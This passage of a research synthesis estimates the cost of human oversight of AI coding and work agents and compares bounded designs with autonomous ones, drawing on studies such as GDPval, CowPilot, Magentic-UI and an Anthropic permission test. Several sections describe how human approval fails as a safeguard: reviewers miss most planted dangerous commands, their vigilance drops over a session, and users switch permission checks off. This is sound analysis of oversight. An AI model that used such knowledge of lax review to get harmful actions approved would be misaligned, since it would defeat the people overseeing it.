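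Assuming the same β for the workflow and the agent is convenient but may well be wrong. If workflows do especially badly on long tasks because nobody can foresee the later steps, the workflow's curve should fall more steeply than the agent's. If the two curves turned out to be parallel, the workflow would be weaker at every length, and long tasks would need no special treatment.

Existing studies come close to this question but don't answer it. Metzger's single calls matched the agent on short texts and fell far behind on whole works, but he varied the amount of text, and only for one kind of task. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* summarises a forum post about the horizons of models that are not allowed to write out a chain of thought. That restricts the models' reasoning, so it does not show how much of the horizon depends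 on the freedom to choose steps.

METR's tasks would suit the experiment because they already have human completion times and automatic scoring. Researchers would need to run a matched comparison of an agent, a fixed workflow and a single call on every task, and report separately the tasks that a single call cannot attempt, such as those that require operating a running system.

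## Experiments that price human oversight

The firm's $0.50 for a workflow run and $2.00 for an agent run cover only the model calls. A programmer still has to check every patch and fix the bugs the system could not, and even a few minutes of that work costs more than either run.

### Adding people to the bill

The expected cost of one finished task is

E[C] = M + R·W + (1 − p)·H

where M is the price of the model calls, R is the time a person spends reviewing the result, W is that person's wage, p is the success rate and H is the cost of a person doing the task from scratch.

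Suppose the programmer costs $60 an hour and needs 30 minutes to fix a bug by hand. Reviewing the workflow's patch takes 3 minutes, and reviewing the agent's patch, which may touch more files, takes 5 minutes.

| Cost for 100 bugs | Workflow | Agent | Programmer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $50 | $200 | $0 |
| Review | $300 | $500 | $0 |
| Fixing bugs by hand | $1,200 (40 bugs) | $750 (25 bugs) | $3,000 (100 bugs) |
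| Total | $1,550 | $1,450 | $3,000 |

On model spending alone, the workflow cost less than a third as much per solved bug as the agent. With the programmer's time included, the agent is $100 cheaper in total, because its 15 extra fixes save $450 of manual work, while it adds $150 in model calls and $200 in review.

The agent stays cheaper as long as its patches take less than 3 minutes longer to review than the workflow's. In the example, they take 2 minutes longer. If reviewing an agent's patch took 6 minutes, the two designs would cost the same, and at 7 minutes the workflow would be $100 cheaper. Cutting the workflow's review from 3 minutes to 1 would also make it $100 cheaper. Only the difference between the two review times affects which design is cheaper, so if both reviews took 10 minutes, the agent would be $300 cheaper.

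All this assumes that the review catches every failure. If it catches only a share d of them, and each one that gets through costs L, the formula becomes

E[C] = M + R·W + (1 − p)·[d·H + (1 − d)·L]

Suppose each missed failure costs $300. If the programmer catches 90% of the failures from either design, the workflow costs $2,630 and the agent $2,125, so the agent's cost advantage grows. But the agent's mistakes may be harder to spot, because it has usually kept working until the tests pass. If the programmer still catches 90% of the workflow's failures but fewer than about 83% of the agent's, the workflow is cheaper.

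The same formula can be used to decide whether to review the agent's patches at all. Each review costs $5, and a quarter of reviews find a failure, which costs $30 to repair, so reviewing saves money only if a missed failure costs more than $50. Per 100 bugs, review adds $250 if a missed failure costs $40 and saves $6,250 if it costs $300. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the threshold rises to $130. Better agents therefore make review harder to justify on cost, unless the rare failures are very expensive.

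### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, applies this formula to professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. The deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's deliverable against a professional's, without labels.

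A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, which costs $361 at median wages. Assessing a deliverable took 109 minutes, or $86. The study then compared the cost of a professional working alone with three ways of using a model:

- **Model only.** The user accepts whatever the model produces, and the cost is M.
- **One try.** A professional reviews the output and does the task from scratch if it is not good enough. This is the formula above, with the model's win rate against the professional as p.
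- **Repeated tries.** The professional keeps asking the model until an output is good enough, which costs (M + R·W) / p on average.

The table shows how many times cheaper each option is than the professional alone. Values below 1 mean that using the model costs more.

| Model | Win rate | Model only | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
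| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

With GPT-5 and one try, a task costs about $307: 76 cents for the model, $86 for the review and $220 for the redone work. The price of model calls hardly matters in an account like this. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate by 5 points, which is worth $18 per task under the formula, more than twenty times the price of the model call.

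Trying a model saves money only if it wins more than about 24% of the time ($86/$361), and GPT-4o fell short of that. Even a model that always won would need an $86 review, so it could cut costs by a factor of at most about 4.2. This is Gwern's Amdahl's law argument with measured numbers.

The estimate for GPT-5 depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The formula includes the cost of a professional redoing every task on which the model lost. When additional experts rated the losing deliverables, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only that 29%, the cost would fall from $307 to about $151.

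Expensive mistakes would reduce the savings from using GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left them out. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for outputs such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is roughly 1.8% of all tasks. If none of these were caught, an average damage of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten, the average damage would have to be about $30,000 to cancel the savings.

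The repeated-tries figures are probably less reliable than the one-try figures. They use one average win rate for all tasks, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, as the earlier results on repeated runs showed. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the opposite error, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and review the next version faster. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length.

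GDPval's models could search the web and run code, so they worked much like autonomous agents with a review at the end. The study estimates the cost of that review but does not compare the agent with a bounded design. Its review times do help in deciding whether to split an eight-hour task into stages. In that comparison, an extra check on a two-hour stage was worthwhile if it took less than about 34 minutes, or about 18 minutes at OpenAI's lower success rates. GDPval's reviews took 27% as long as the task, which would be 32 minutes for a two-hour stage, just under the first limit and well over the second. But GDPval's graders were seeing the task for the first time and comparing at least two deliverables, so someone who knows the project could probably check a stage faster.

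### Adding a little human help

GDPval involves a person only at the end. In other experiments, people can step in while the agent works, and a little help can greatly increase success, at least with models from 2024 and early 2025.

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension in which an agent proposes its next click or keystroke and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. Users can also take over for a few steps and then hand control back. On 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, the agent running on GPT-4o solved 48% alone, people solved 89% alone, and the two together solved 95%. In joint sessions, people took an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps (15.2%), compared with 9.9 steps when working alone.

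This is a large gain from one step of help, but counting steps understates the user's effort. A user who has five seconds to stop a bad action has to watch all the good ones too. The users were also three of the researchers who built the system, and the joint mode's lead over people alone amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the agent solved 4% of tasks alone. The joint mode solved 81%, but the person took almost half the steps and would have done better without the agent.

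*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that lets the user edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser, and answer questions when the agent is stuck. The researchers tested it on 162 GAIA questions, with another language model playing the user. The agent, running on GPT-4o, scored 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. It scored 42.6% with a simulated user that lacked the plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

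The agent asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, about once each time. But that user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had not produced one. Some of the 22-point gain therefore comes from the simulated user doing the task with access to a solution plan, rather than guiding the agent. The simulated user also gave the answer away by accident in 6% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues consider the result a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user can step in at any time. But a real user can also be slow, distracted or wrong, so the true value could be lower than the result.

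The accounting formula converts the gain into a limit on human time. If a task takes a person 30 minutes, 21.6 more successes per 100 save about 6.5 minutes per task. The help saves time overall if checking the plan and answering the agent's questions take less than that on average. Experiments with simulated users don't measure how long real users would take.

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 real people worked with a GPT-4o agent in a shared workspace over 150 sessions. They planned a trip, analysed a table of data or wrote the related-work section of a paper, then compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. People mostly steered the agent by message, and between 21% and 32% of their actions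 were direct changes to the workspace.

These preferences overstate what oversight adds. The autonomous agent never learned the user's tastes, such as which sights to include in the trip, so it lost partly because it lacked information that a longer opening request could have supplied. The judges had also helped to make one of the two results. In simulated sessions limited to 30 steps, the autonomous GPT-4o agent delivered a travel plan in 87% of cases and the best collaborative version in 74%, although the collaborative version's plans were better. The real users always reached a finished result.

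The fourth experiment, *Code with Me or for Me* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), gave 20 students two coding tools with different amounts of autonomy. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions, but in this study the student had to run everything. OpenHands is an agent that edits files, runs the code and debugs it. Each student spent up to 40 minutes on a task with each tool, and both tasks were of the same type: analysing data from the web, adding a feature or fixing a bug. All the students used Copilot regularly, but none had used a coding agent.

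The students solved 5 of 20 tasks (25%) with Copilot and 12 of 20 (60%) with the agent. Chen and colleagues had deliberately picked problems that existing agents had not solved alone, so the students probably contributed to the agent's success here. On the tasks they solved, the students spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent.

The comparison isn't matched, because OpenHands always ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet while students using Copilot could choose among several models. Three of the four researchers list All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, as an affiliation. Still, a 35-point gap is large, and the students' recordings suggest one reason. With Copilot, they spent much of their time installing software and running code by hand, which OpenHands did for them.

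| Experiment | People | Model behind the agent | With less human help or less autonomy | With the person and agent together | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | 3 researchers, 27 tasks | GPT-4o | 48% (agent alone) | 95% | 15.2% of steps |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Simulated user, 162 tasks | GPT-4o | 30.3% (agent alone) | 51.9% | Help in 10% of tasks, final answer in 18% |
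| Shao and colleagues | 99 people, 150 sessions | GPT-4o | Agent's result preferred in 14–34% of sessions | Joint result preferred in 66–86% | Mostly messages |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 students | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% (Copilot) | 60% | 12.5 of 27.9 minutes |

Every model in the table is old by late-2026 standards. Current agents would fail fewer of these tasks, so a person could improve the results less. The benefit may well be as large as before on harder tasks, but these results can't confirm that. Public leaderboards seldom include designs with human oversight, for reasons the next section explains.

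### Waiting and switching

The accounting formula includes the minutes a person spends on a task but leaves out the time the person and the agent spend waiting for each other.

In the student experiment, tasks solved with the agent took 27.9 minutes on average, but the student was busy for only 12.5 of those minutes. At $60 an hour, the average success cost $12.50 of the student's time if the student used the other 15 minutes productively, and $27.90 if not. A success with Copilot cost $25.10. On tasks that both tools can solve, the agent is cheaper only for people who can use the waiting time. Some students couldn't, and one described "just kind of sitting there".

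Failed attempts matter more than waiting, though. If every failed attempt took the full 40 minutes, the students spent 145 minutes per solved task with Copilot and 55 with the agent, including waiting time.

A person can fill the gaps by running several agents at once, but only up to a point. Two agents like the one in the experiment would occupy a person for 25 of every 28 minutes, so a third would mostly wait in a queue. Switching between agents also takes effort. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people run three web tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. The main complaint, raised by eight of them, was slow responses. Several found it easy to return to a task that had continued without them, but two did not, and one of these said it was hard to work out what the agent had done in the meantime. In the bug-fixing example, one extra minute per bug spent remembering where things stood would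 eliminate the agent's $100 advantage.

An agent under approval has the particular cost of waiting for the programmer. Suppose the firm's agent runs 30 commands per bug and the programmer takes ten seconds to read and approve each one. That adds 5 minutes, or $5, per bug. If approval changes nothing else, the 100 bugs now cost $1,950, a third more than with the autonomous agent and also more than with the workflow. To recover the extra $500 through better results, approval would have to reduce the agent's failures from 25 to about 8.

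The delay can be much longer than the reading time. If a programmer is busy elsewhere and takes five minutes to respond to each request, the agent waits two and a half hours per bug. Review queues inside firms can add to this, as a later section describes.

Asking less often shortens the wait. If only 2 of the 30 commands needed approval, it would fall from two and a half hours to ten minutes. Magentic-UI labels each type of action in advance as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Scrolling a page goes ahead without approval, uploading a file always needs it, and for the cases in between, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask. Even so, six of the 12 participants thought that a request to approve adding items to a shopping cart was unnecessary, while several wanted to approve payments.

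Letting the person and the agent work at the same time also helps. Shao and colleagues built a second version of their system in which the two had to take turns, and recruited 20 professionals per task to try both versions. In both travel planning and data analysis, 70% preferred the version without turn-taking, though the quality of the results differed little.

### Approvals granted without reading

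An approval step protects the firm only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But when the agent showed users a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

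Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Testers with nothing at stake may have read less carefully than developers working on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to publish a low figure. These concerns explain the decline over a session less easily, since the same kind of tester, in the same environment, caught fewer commands after more requests.

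Approval is a much more expensive safety measure when programmers miss most dangerous commands. Suppose one bug in 1,000 leads the agent to propose a dangerous command. At $5 of approvals per bug, the firm spends $5,000 for each dangerous command proposed. That would be the price of stopping one if the programmer always noticed, but it rises to about $37,000 at the testers' 13.6% detection rate and $100,000 at a 5% rate. People who approve without reading also take less than ten seconds on each request, which lowers both the true cost and the protection.

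Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An architectural cost calculated for an agent that needs approval would be wrong for these sessions, because the agent runs autonomously.

The company gives one figure for the output lost to interruptions. Business customers who use its automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Those customers chose the mode and may be heavier users, so approvals probably account for only part of the difference.

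People reject plans far more often than single commands, so asking them to approve one plan may protect a firm more than asking them to approve its thirty steps. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study made a similar point, and one said planning with the agent was their favourite part of the interface for safety reasons. But the higher rejection rate does not prove that oversight is better. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many they would catch.

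### When the person makes the result worse

Adding a person can also make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, a small effect by convention. Hedges' g expresses a gap as a fraction of the normal spread in scores.

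People working with AI usually performed better than people working alone, but the combination tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

The average combines two opposite patterns. Combining people with AI tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, but giving a person the final decision tended to lower the result where the AI did better. One example was spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on tasks that called for a decision and showed more promise on creative work. Approving a command is a decision of the kind on which people added little.

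Overruling a better system also adds cost in the bug-fixing example. The formula assumed that the programmer never rejects a good patch. If the programmer rejects one good patch in ten and fixes the bug by hand, the agent's cost rises by $225 and the workflow's by $180. The agent's cost rises more because it produces more good patches, so its lead over the workflow shrinks from $100 to $55.

The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's agents. Some newer results fit the same pattern. Of the four experiments above, only CowPilot tested real people alone, the agent alone and the two together. The combination narrowly beat both with GPT-4o, but with the weak Llama model it scored 81%, below the 89% that people reached alone. In the Magentic-UI test, the agent reached only 52% even with help from the better-informed simulated user, while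 people answer about 92% of the same questions correctly.

In both tests the person performed better than the agent, so a firm that uses such an agent gives up some accuracy to save the person's time. Once an agent outperforms its reviewers at a task, giving them the final say reduces accuracy as well as taking time. Which case applies depends on how well the agent does alone compared with the people who would check it, and GPT-5's 39% on GDPval suggests that experts were still ahead on most professional work in 2025.

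## Why most benchmarks cannot score a design with a person in it

The experiments in which people worked with a model were mostly small, because researchers had to recruit and pay the participants. Most published agent scores come from public benchmarks, where software runs the whole test and nobody is present to approve a command or answer a question.

### What happens to an agent that asks

A typical benchmark supplies a task, collects a finished product and scores it automatically. In the data-curation test by Kang and colleagues, the agent works in an isolated workspace that contains a task brief, the pool of training examples and a starter script. It submits its chosen examples with a typed command. The software checks their format and number, compares them with the test questions to catch leaks, then trains a model on them and scores it. If a submission fails a check, the software returns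 it for the agent to try again.

Suppose the firm enters its agent under approval in a benchmark of this kind, with the same 100 bugs as before. The agent asks permission to run its first command, and nobody replies. If the tester lets the time run out, the agent scores zero. If the tester turns approval off, the system becomes the autonomous agent and fixes 75 bugs. The firm may also decide not to enter. The architectural cost of approval is therefore recorded as 75 points, as zero, or not at all, and none of these results measures how the agent performs with a programmer beside it.

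A coding benchmark can score a fixed workflow because software can grade its patch, but the score leaves out the programmer who would review the patch before merging it. A purely advisory system like Karnofsky's tool AI produces nothing the benchmark can grade until somebody acts on its advice.

### Four obstacles to adding a person

When a person works with the system, the score depends on that person's skill. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) identify skill at working with AI as a particularly important confounder and suggest that researchers start by learning to measure it. Unskilled overseers inflate the architectural cost because they make a bounded design look worse than it would be in a competent firm, while overseers who built the system, like the three researchers who tested CowPilot, deflate it.

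Repeated runs are also expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, mostly for computing. Having an overseer paid $60 an hour spend five minutes on each run would have added about $109,000. A person who has solved a task remembers the answer, so each repeat also needs a new person. Small samples don't bias the estimate, but they can detect only large gaps. Readers may take "no significant difference" to mean that a bounded design does not reduce performance.

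Leaderboards don't report how much time people spend helping. If an overseer's help raised the firm's agent from 75 bugs to 90, the leaderboard would show a 15-point gain whether the help took two minutes per bug or forty. This omission makes the bounded design look more efficient than it is.

The person could also do the task themselves, which biases the estimate in the same direction. CowPilot's users solved 89% of their tasks without the agent, so a high joint score is weak evidence of the agent's contribution. Limiting the overseer to yes-or-no answers would prevent this, but it would also remove the corrections that make oversight useful, and so overstate the performance cost.

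Kulveit and colleagues think that researchers can manage these problems. They propose shared test platforms, participants hired through contractors as in clinical trials, and experiments in which each person works under every condition, so that differences in skill cancel out. They would keep cheap tests without people for basic screening, use simulated people while developing a design, and save real participants for systems close to release. They justify the extra expense by arguing that benchmarks influence what developers build, and that testing models alone encourages developers to replace people. They give little direct evidence for this claim about incentives.

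### Simulated users

The cheapest substitute for a person is another language model. τ-bench, described earlier, uses one to play the customer, and *τ²-bench* adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools for changing settings on a device. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, explain that the score depends mainly on the state of the database or device when the conversation ends. They also report that, in an experiment by the benchmark's developers, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about 18 points when it had to work through a customer instead of controlling all the tools itself. A person in the loop can therefore make a task harder, because the agent has to get information from them and give instructions they can follow.

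The choice of simulated user can affect a benchmark score as much as the design under test. Yang and Shi cite Seshadri and colleagues (2026), who kept the agent fixed on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate varied between 67.0% and 75.9%. On a smaller, difficulty-balanced set of the tasks, human participants in the United States succeeded on 45.2%. Because the task sets differ, the gap of 20 to 30 points only roughly indicates how much simulated customers differ from real ones. Zhou and colleagues (2026), also cited by Yang and Shi, found many simulators too cooperative. In one of Yang and Shi's own comparisons, a single agent and a team of agents tied under one simulator, but the team led by 10 points under another.

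An over-cooperative simulator inflates the scores of any design that relies on the user, so the design's architectural cost looks too low. Simulated users also don't get tired. Kulveit and colleagues say that current simulators probably underrepresent fatigue, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A simulator that checks its fiftieth request as carefully as its first would overstate the protection that approval gives.

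These simulated users also act as customers. They ask for things, supply details late and sometimes demand what the policy forbids, but they don't judge whether the agent's next step is safe. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a set of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, has a similar limit. Its simulated colleagues test whether the agent can communicate, and its software scores checkpoints and finished work.

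*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an advisory design. On seven work tasks, one model wrote guidance, a weaker model used it to produce the deliverable, and a panel of language models judged the result without knowing its source. On five of the seven tasks, the model that produced the best deliverable on its own was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model. A person can ignore bad advice more easily than a weak model can, so these results probably exaggerate the harm bad advice would do to a person's work. But they suggest that a firm might want a different base model for an adviser than for an agent. If so, a matched comparison that uses the best agent model for both designs would overstate the performance lost by choosing an advisory one.

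### Scoring the person and the model together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task jointly and receive one score. A project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, specifies the parts: who the person is and what training they get, what both parties can see and do, and how the test counts results, tokens and time. It summarises a model i by a production function

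Y = f<sub>i</sub>(K, L)

where K is the token budget, L is minutes of human time and Y is the team's performance. The person alone scores f<sub>i</sub>(0, L), and the model alone scores f<sub>i</sub>(K, 0).

The slope ∂f<sub>i</sub>/∂L, the gain from one more minute of human time, is the most useful quantity for a buyer. In the bug-fixing example, each failure requires 30 minutes of manual work, so another minute of help per bug saves time overall only if it raises the success rate by more than 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. Leaderboards and most human studies do not report this slope. The laboratory's page describes its evaluations as still in preparation and gives no results.

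Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on programming in *CentaurEval*. Each of 45 students and recent graduates attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot's agent, with an hour per task. Claude Sonnet 4 also attempted 450 tasks through the same agent, once fully alone and once with a researcher who cleared procedural failures but gave no hints. A failed attempt counts as 60 minutes in the average times.

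| Condition | Attempts | Solved | Average time | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90 | 18.9% | 53 min | 0 |
| Agent alone | 450 | 0.7% | 60 min | 0.50 million |
| Agent, with procedural failures cleared | 450 | 2.9% | 58 min | 0.52 million |
| Person and agent | 90 | 31.1% | 47 min | 2.20 million |

The pair's 30-point lead over the agent comes mostly from how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The pair's 12-point lead over people working alone is more informative. It was significant in a paired test (p = 0.007), though the confidence intervals are wide. Luo and colleagues note that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone, so the result may not hold for long.

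The published averages imply that a successful attempt took about 25 minutes alone and 17 minutes with the agent at all three levels of difficulty. This looks odd because harder tasks normally take longer, even when people solve them, so these averages are a weak basis for putting a price on people's time. People could also use the agent however they liked, so the joint score doesn't measure any particular design, such as one in which a person approves every step.

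Software fills each of the test's 45 templates with new names, data sizes and settings. This reduces the problem of repeated runs, because a second person can attempt an equivalent task without having seen the first version.

### Expert feedback between attempts

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Upwork, built *UpBench* from 322 real jobs on the company's online marketplace for freelancers. All were simple, fixed-price jobs that a client had paid for. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the result met every criterion marked critical or important. An agent attempted each job, a freelancer graded the result and commented on each criterion, and the agent used the comments to revise its work on most of the jobs it had failed.

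| Model | First attempt | After feedback and one retry | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The gains of 11 to 14 points may not come from the feedback. Yi and colleagues did not let the agents retry the same jobs without comments, and they acknowledge that some jobs might have succeeded with a second attempt alone. They also did not measure how often two freelancers would agree on a mark, so some jobs that succeeded after feedback may only have had a more lenient grader. The agents had no web access, and better-equipped agents might have left less for the freelancers to correct.

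Yi and colleagues also model when feedback is worth buying, using the cost of each extra success, as in the firm's choice between its workflow and its agent. With Claude's 11.5-point gain, a finished job must be worth more than about 8.7 times the extra cost. The instructions asked for criteria that take a minute or two each at most to check, so a review might take 20 minutes. At $60 an hour, feedback would then be worth buying only for jobs worth more than about $174. If a plain retry would have produced half the gain, feedback would account for only the other half, and the threshold would double.

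### A benchmark for all four configurations

Kulveit and colleagues sketch a test on real GitHub issues with four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, and the two together either at the same time or taking turns. It would record issues resolved, time taken, how often people were right to accept or overrule the model, and whether their unaided skill changed afterwards. The sketch does not separate a single call, a fixed workflow and an agent under approval, so it could not price the choice among them. A benchmark that did would need the following:

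1. One base model should run as a single call, a fixed workflow, an agent under approval and an autonomous agent, with the same tools and information. People should review the finished work from each, and another group should do the tasks without AI.
2. A fixed pool of overseers should work in every configuration, on a different version of each task each time. Publishing their unaided scores would help later researchers compare their own participants with the pool.
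3. The software should log human minutes, separating active work from waiting, and record who made each change. A reader could then tell guidance from a person taking over.
4. Each session should have a random limit on human time, such as 0, 2, 5 or 15 minutes, or none. The results would give a curve of success against human time for every design, and the group without AI would show how much people achieve in the same minutes.
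5. Some tasks should contain a planted harmful command, because a success rate gives approval no credit for the damage it prevents.

Detecting a gap between 75% and 65% takes about 330 independent sessions per configuration at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If people average 10 minutes per session with a model and 30 minutes per task without one, the whole test takes about 385 hours, or $23,100 at $60 an hour. That is less than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent. Each further base model would add another 220 hours, so the expense becomes a serious obstacle only for a leaderboard that tests dozens of models. Splitting the sessions among five time limits would leave about 66 at each, enough for a rough curve.

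The benchmark should report costs at several wage rates, because the ranking of designs can depend on them. In the earlier accounts for 100 bugs, the workflow needed 25 hours of a programmer's time and $50 of model calls, and the agent needed just under 21 hours and $200. The two cost the same at $36 an hour. At $20 an hour the workflow is cheaper, costing $550 while the agent costs $617. The agent is cheaper by $100 at $60 an hour and by $475 at $150 an hour.

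## Estimates from firms and developers at work

Many firms have chosen between bounded designs and more autonomous agents for their own work. Their choices, and the output of developers who adopted more autonomous tools, give some evidence of the size of the performance gap outside benchmarks. But the people in these studies usually picked their own tools and tasks, so the estimates also reflect who used each design and for what.

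### What firms have deployed

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. The builders called their systems agents, but 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of steps in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model works on its own only within each step. Only one team let its model explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic tests.

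In the survey, 68% of the systems ran fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The teams gave reliability as the main reason. Most had no quick automatic check like a test suite, and an insurance system's mistakes may show up only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. Waiting for a person also caused them little trouble, because 15 of the 20 systems could run in the background.

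Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability for control, but their data cannot show how much. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their system with a non-agentic alternative, and those alternatives were existing software or people, not a bounded system built on the same base model. A team would choose a fixed workflow if it performed almost as well as an agent, but also if it performed much worse and mistakes had severe consequences.

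The sample favours systems that worked well enough to deploy, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. The sample also predates the stronger models of 2026. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

### Three generations of coding tools

The largest study that separates degrees of autonomy is by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguish three kinds of tool:

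- **Autocomplete** suggests code as the developer types.
- **Interactive agents** edit files and run code while the developer watches and approves changes. This is close to an agent under approval.
- **Autonomous agents** take an assigned task, work on a remote machine and return a pull request, which is a proposed change for someone to review and merge.

For autocomplete and interactive agents, the study matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted the tool and had been similarly active one year earlier. It used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. But any other change between the two years can look like an effect of the tool. For autonomous agents, the study counted the work the agent had authored, which was zero before adoption.

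The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the developer's earlier average. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
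| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding the columns gives the study's best-known result, that AI raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. The 30% figure includes no contribution from autonomous agents, because they cannot publish releases themselves.

The columns also give a rough architectural cost. A developer with all three tools makes about 2.79 times as many commits as before. One without autonomous agents makes about 2.45 times as many, which is 12% fewer than with all three. The loss is 29% for pull requests and 9% for projects worked on. Real losses would probably be smaller, since a developer without an autonomous agent could do some of its tasks with an interactive one.

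These comparisons are not matched. Autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022, while agent users adopted theirs in 2025, when base models were much better. Different people also chose different tools. Interactive use of Claude Code raised commits by 199% and interactive use of GitHub's agent raised them by 43%, but Demirer and colleagues cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the tools and how much from their users.

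People also tend to adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had little lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, raised them by 23%. If all of that 23% came from adopting at a busy time, correcting for it would remove most of the 36% for autocomplete but leave most of the 109% for interactive agents.

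### From written code to released software

Gains shrink at each stage because each stage also needs people's time. Someone has to review the extra code, fit it into the project and decide when the software is ready to release. Demirer and colleagues model this with a formula for how a gain at one stage carries over to the next:

G′ = [θG<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here G is the factor by which output rises at one stage and G′ the factor at the next, if people put in the same effort as before. The weight θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one's output, and σ measures how easily extra output can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With these values, doubling output at one stage raises output at the next by 43% and at the one after that by 25%.

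With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases, which come five stages later, by only about 9%. The measured gain was 10% from autocomplete and 20% from interactive agents. The gain from agents was probably larger because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

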